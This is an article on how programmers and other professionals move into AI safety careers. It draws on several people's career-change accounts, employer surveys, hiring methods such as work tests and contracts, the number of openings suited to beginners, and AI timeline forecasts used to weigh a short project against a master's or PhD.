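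AISafety.com has since launched its redesigned events page. That should give Marais a finished project to show employers, although the announcement, *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs*, does not name any designers.

### Four other attempts

Jeff Kaufman had been a programmer for 14 years when he left Google on Friday 10 June 2022. He started at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, now SecureBio's detection team, the following Monday. *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* (Kaufman, 2022) explains that he had returned to Google in 2017 to earn money to donate, because he couldn't find more direct work that suited him.

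Kaufman led six people at Google before moving into biosecurity, where he mostly wrote code and analysed data on his own project. In *My Mid-Career Transition into Biosecurity*, Kaufman (2023) listed programming, Unix tools, technical writing and planning among the skills that carried over. He had to learn about diseases and sequencing, and wished he had known more about data analysis. He is now a co-lead at SecureBio, according to his CV.

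He advises people who donate a lot to apply for a job and then ask the organisation whether it would rather have their time or their money. An employer that prefers the money probably has another candidate who is almost as good.

*How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy operations* describes the path of a less experienced engineer, who left a software job in 2023, at the end of their studies, and expected to need several years to get into AI safety. They volunteered at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation. In December they ignored a group chat advertisement for someone to run a policy event, because it asked for an intern with event experience. CeSIA's director then personally suggested they apply, and they started in January 2024. The event went well, but they wished they had made a fixed amount of weekly mentoring a condition of taking the job.

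Jim Chapman kept the most detailed records, although he was an urban planning consultant with engineering degrees, not a programmer. His *From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) reports that he had spent about 740 hours on the career change by the end of 2024. Two-thirds went on courses, coaching, reading and conversations with about 140 people. Job applications took 11%, or roughly four hours each. He made 51 applications in 16 months and was rejected 50 times before MATS hired him as operations director in June 2025. Chapman thought his core skills had barely changed, but he had gained an understanding of the field and people in it who could vouch for him.

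In *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, a Canadian developer describes a failed attempt to move into AI safety. They had programmed full-time for about five years before starting a policy master's, partly funded by scholarships. They wrote a thesis on how states can prepare for AI crises, sent research summaries to a senior official and did a government internship. After graduating in October 2025, they applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation connected with the *International AI Safety Report* that had vacancies. They got no interviews and gave up in 2026.

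Officials and doctoral students had told this developer that they sounded very well qualified, but the developer had no good answer when an application form asked for the most impactful area of AI governance they had worked on. The events organiser had even less policy experience, but someone who had seen them work knew of a vacancy. Luck and location also mattered, since the Canadian government was likely to be cutting spending when the developer graduated. These accounts come from five people who chose to write about their job searches, so they can't show how often any route works.

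They also include little about money. Chapman's coaching was free, and employers paid him $1,510 for work tests, but he travelled to four conferences and could afford to work part-time. For most programmers, lost salary would be the largest cost. Someone who leaves a $180,000 job and takes nine months to find another gives up $135,000 before tax.

### What employers recommend

The 38 leaders whom 80,000 Hours surveyed in 2025 most often recommended BlueDot's courses and Talos, followed by MATS, GovAI's fellowships, the ERA:AI Fellowship in Cambridge and the Pivotal Research Fellowship. BlueDot's courses are the only option on this list for someone who can't take several months off, since the rest are fellowships or similar programmes. Several leaders thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship gave enough context to people who were talented or had one to three years of relevant experience, except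 in technical AI research, where a course is not enough.

They also recommended start-ups as places to learn engineering, operations and working fast. A programmer at a start-up may run a hiring round or choose the payroll system, which would be useful experience at a small nonprofit. They had the most trouble finding Mandarin speakers, Europeans who know the field, good chiefs of staff and people with policy experience. A programmer who already speaks Mandarin or has built up an organisation should say so prominently in an application.

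Getting hired sounds easier in the survey than in BlueDot Impact's own *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, in which hiring managers wanted people who could take charge of work with little help. They expected engineers to be able to turn vague requirements into a working system in an unfamiliar setting, and to help a junior colleague with a difficult bug. A few impressive projects, not necessarily in AI safety, could replace years of experience. Applicants also had to explain in their own words why the risk matters. The article ends by promoting BlueDot's free course, so its claim that context is the biggest barrier for capable people deserves some caution.

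80,000 Hours' respondents strongly advised people to publish their work, including blog posts, videos and useful tools. They wanted evidence that applicants could do the job and were energetic and reasonable. Marais had heard the same advice repeatedly but doubted that writing was a good use of time for people such as operations specialists.

Ben West replied that, as an employer, he shared her doubts. He would tell candidates to demonstrate success at the work they want to be hired for, which usually doesn't involve writing. He made an exception for jobs where success is hard to show. A recruiter, for example, can't publish confidential decisions about candidates but can write about how to recruit well.

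West's rule is better for most programmers, and it fits much of the survey's advice, since a tool is also public work. Another reader suggested that Marais design interfaces for evaluations, which would show both her skill and how it helps safety. An engineer who wants to work on data systems could speed up a slow open-source program and record the improvement. An employer would learn much less about that person's engineering from an essay on AI risk, although the essay might show that they understand the organisation's purpose.

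Writing can also discourage people who would be useful in other ways. One software engineer who replied to Marais had tried writing first and felt that others were already making the same points better. He then volunteered for a small research group and was proud of his work there, but struggled to contribute much alongside a full-time job.

### References, work tests and short contracts

Employers combine several kinds of evidence because each one is unreliable. Suppose 10 of 100 applicants would do a job well, and 80% of them pass a work test, but so do 20% of the others. Eight good candidates and 18 weaker ones pass, so only 31% of those who pass are good. A second, independent and equally accurate check raises this to 64%, but the two checks together reject nearly four of the ten good candidates. Rejection is therefore weaker evidence against an applicant than it seems.

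References take an employer little effort to check and can cover months of work. Three of the references Chapman offered MATS dated from his career change, one from contract work for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) and two from Catalyze Impact's incubator. He had spent six months as the unpaid, part-time chief operating officer of a small research group he met at the incubator. MATS's directors knew of, or had connections to, all the AI safety and effective altruism groups on his CV. A reference from a planning firm they didn't know would probably have helped him less, even though he had worked there for 20 years.

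This system excludes people who can't afford to work unpaid or travel to meet the right people. Karen Alston, a professional in the same position as Marais, wondered whether the field was selecting people who could live with long uncertainty over those who could contribute most. Alston's mentor was leaving because the mentor needed an income. Marais thought some of this selection might be appropriate in a field that depends on a few donors. But whether someone can go a year without pay depends on their savings and family support, and is a poor test of how they would react if their employer lost a grant.

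Work tests are fairer to people without contacts. *Predictors of success in hiring CEA's full-stack engineer* describes a hiring round with 85 applicants that included a trial task. Traditional qualifications were almost uncorrelated with getting an offer. A single round produces too few offers to rule out a real relationship, but this one does show that applicants with weaker CVs can beat those with stronger ones.

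Interviews can test skills too. *Experiences and learnings from both sides* is an account by someone who looked for jobs in AI safety before hiring for Apollo Research. As an applicant, he tended to assume he had been rejected by mistake, until he learned who had got the job. After running 70 to 100 interviews in a year, he thought that a good question quickly revealed the limits of someone's knowledge, and that it was very hard to fake being a good machine learning engineer for an hour. He could not check how the people he rejected would have performed.

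Hiring tests can take many hours. FAR AI's *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)* (2022) listed a 90-minute programming assessment, two one-hour interviews and a paid work trial of one to two weeks. At 40 hours a week for the trial, the total is between 43 and 84 hours. The trial shows FAR AI how an applicant handles real research code and other people's comments, but an applicant with a job may have to use their holiday for it. Parents and carers may find even a weekend test difficult. Chapman did seven work tests that took 27 hours altogether and received $1,510, or about $56 an hour.

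One of Marais's readers proposed hiring somebody "reasonably good" for three months instead of spending three months on recruitment. The employer would learn much more from this than from a test. But an applicant with a secure job would have to resign for a position that might last only three months, so the offer would appeal most to people who were unemployed or freelance.

Short contracts involve less risk for both sides. Marais wants AI safety organisations to use them much more, and is exploring a project to match organisations with freelancers. Freelancing For Good already offers something similar, with a job board, a directory of vetted freelancers and an online community of more than 400 people.

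Josh Davidoff, who works at a foundation outside effective altruism, replied that contracts suit tasks with a clear end and an agreed standard of quality, such as a website, a one-off database clean-up or a defined piece of automation. But someone inside the organisation must first write down what it needs, and a short-staffed team may not have time. He added that checking a freelancer as carefully as an employee costs too much for a small project, yet if the work is poor, the organisation has to find the fault, hire someone else and pay again.

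A programmer can make themselves easier to hire by proposing a specific project rather than offering general help. For example, they could offer to remove duplicate records from an application database in three days for a fixed price, with a test that shows no applicant has been lost. If the project goes well, the client can give a reference based on that work. Chapman created CEA's first operations budget under a contract he got after applying for a job there and meeting its leaders at a conference.

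Contracting excludes people who need a steady income or benefits. A communications consultant in Canada told Marais that contractors there lose access to employment insurance, that jobs using her skills were scarce, and that clients sometimes don't pay. Getting contracts also depends more on connections than people might expect from looking at a public job board. An Australian freelance finance chief got her roles with effective altruist organisations through introductions or people she had met at a conference.

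### How many openings suit beginners

In June 2026, AIS Hiring Snapshot classed about four of 69 openings (6%) as early-career, while about 32 (46%) had senior titles. With so few early-career jobs, two more would have raised their share to nearly 9%. Some of the four may have been temporary, because the count includes internships and fellowships.

The remaining 33 or so titles mostly give no sign of seniority. Some of those jobs could suit a programmer with three years' experience, while others might need ten. The senior group also includes every chief of staff. The leaders in the 2025 survey found good chiefs of staff hard to hire, but thought one to three years' experience could be enough for many jobs outside technical research. A person with three years at a start-up might therefore qualify for a job counted here as senior.

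Anthropic's public job board, counted separately here because most of its jobs are not in safety, had almost the same share of openings for beginners, so the pattern extends beyond tiny nonprofits with nobody to train new staff. But these figures come from job advertisements, and employers may have hired people with less experience than they asked for.

People who have worked in technology for several years have better odds than new graduates, but they still face a lot of competition. In *A Plea to the Laid-off, from an ex-Googler*, Jen advises laid-off technology workers to add a few AI safety applications to their normal job search. One of her examples is an Amazon software engineer who went through a BlueDot incubator and joined the technical staff at Andon Labs. Coefficient Giving funds Jen's work as a community organiser, and she listed her own next job as undecided. A reader whose organisation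 had just finished hiring replied that it had turned down talented, committed applicants.

People who apply for alignment jobs while also looking for ordinary ones lose less if they are rejected. Cameron Holmes, the research manager at MATS, kept his job in finance for the 18 months he spent looking. He applied for ten positions without getting an interview, and worked on a BlueDot technical project in the evenings.

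### Choosing between a project and a degree

The right amount of preparation also depends on how soon AI will transform the work. In a May 2026 podcast that Qureshi (2026) hosted and summarised, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours planned for three scenarios, from AI that outperforms people at most tasks by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He cited Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028.

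In November, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027, which is earlier still. The Forecasting Research Institute polls experts and superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates for AI that beats nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert chose 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

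The two forecasts differ more in date than in substance, because AI could take over AI research years before it masters law, teaching and every other office job. The institute polled its panel in April and May, before METR's October estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The panel's dates are therefore less persuasive, but someone choosing a five-year course still has to consider them.

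The table compares three plans, assuming the project starts in January 2027, the degrees start in September 2027, and finding a job takes six months after each.

| Plan | Starts work | Time in the job before the end of 2027 | Before the end of 2028 | Before the end of 2047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-month project | October 2027 | 3 months | 15 months | About 20 years |
| Two-year master's | March 2030 | None | None | About 18 years |
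| Five-year PhD | March 2033 | None | None | About 15 years |

If AI takes until 2047, a master's must make the person about 14% more useful each year to be worth the delay, and a PhD about 37%. Either gain is plausible for someone who wants to lead research. On the two earlier dates, a person who took either degree would do no work in time, however good the degree was.

These figures understate what PhD students can contribute, since they can publish useful research before they graduate. Useful work may also continue after AI reaches one of these milestones, and regulators and security teams may be busiest just afterwards. A master's is harder to justify if it mainly leads to people advising the student to apply for jobs. The Canadian developer started a master's when public spending looked healthier, but the expected jobs weren't there by graduation.

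Todd thinks only some people should plan for the earliest date. A senior official can influence decisions now, whereas a new graduate may have more influence after some years of learning. An experienced engineer is more like the official, because they already have skills that employers want and mainly lack knowledge of the field. Todd recommends that people like this do some essential reading and a BlueDot course, then a project that employers can inspect. He also suggests asking people at a target organisation what would make someone the best candidate in three months.

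An engineer who spends three months on a project loses little if AI turns out to be decades away, but finishing it doesn't guarantee a job. Chapman sent applications for about 16 months. An engineer who finished a project in March 2027 and then searched for 16 months would start work in August 2028, after the AI Futures Project's date and only five months before Clark's. For anyone who takes the early forecasts seriously, it makes more sense to start applying and asking for small contracts before the project is finished.
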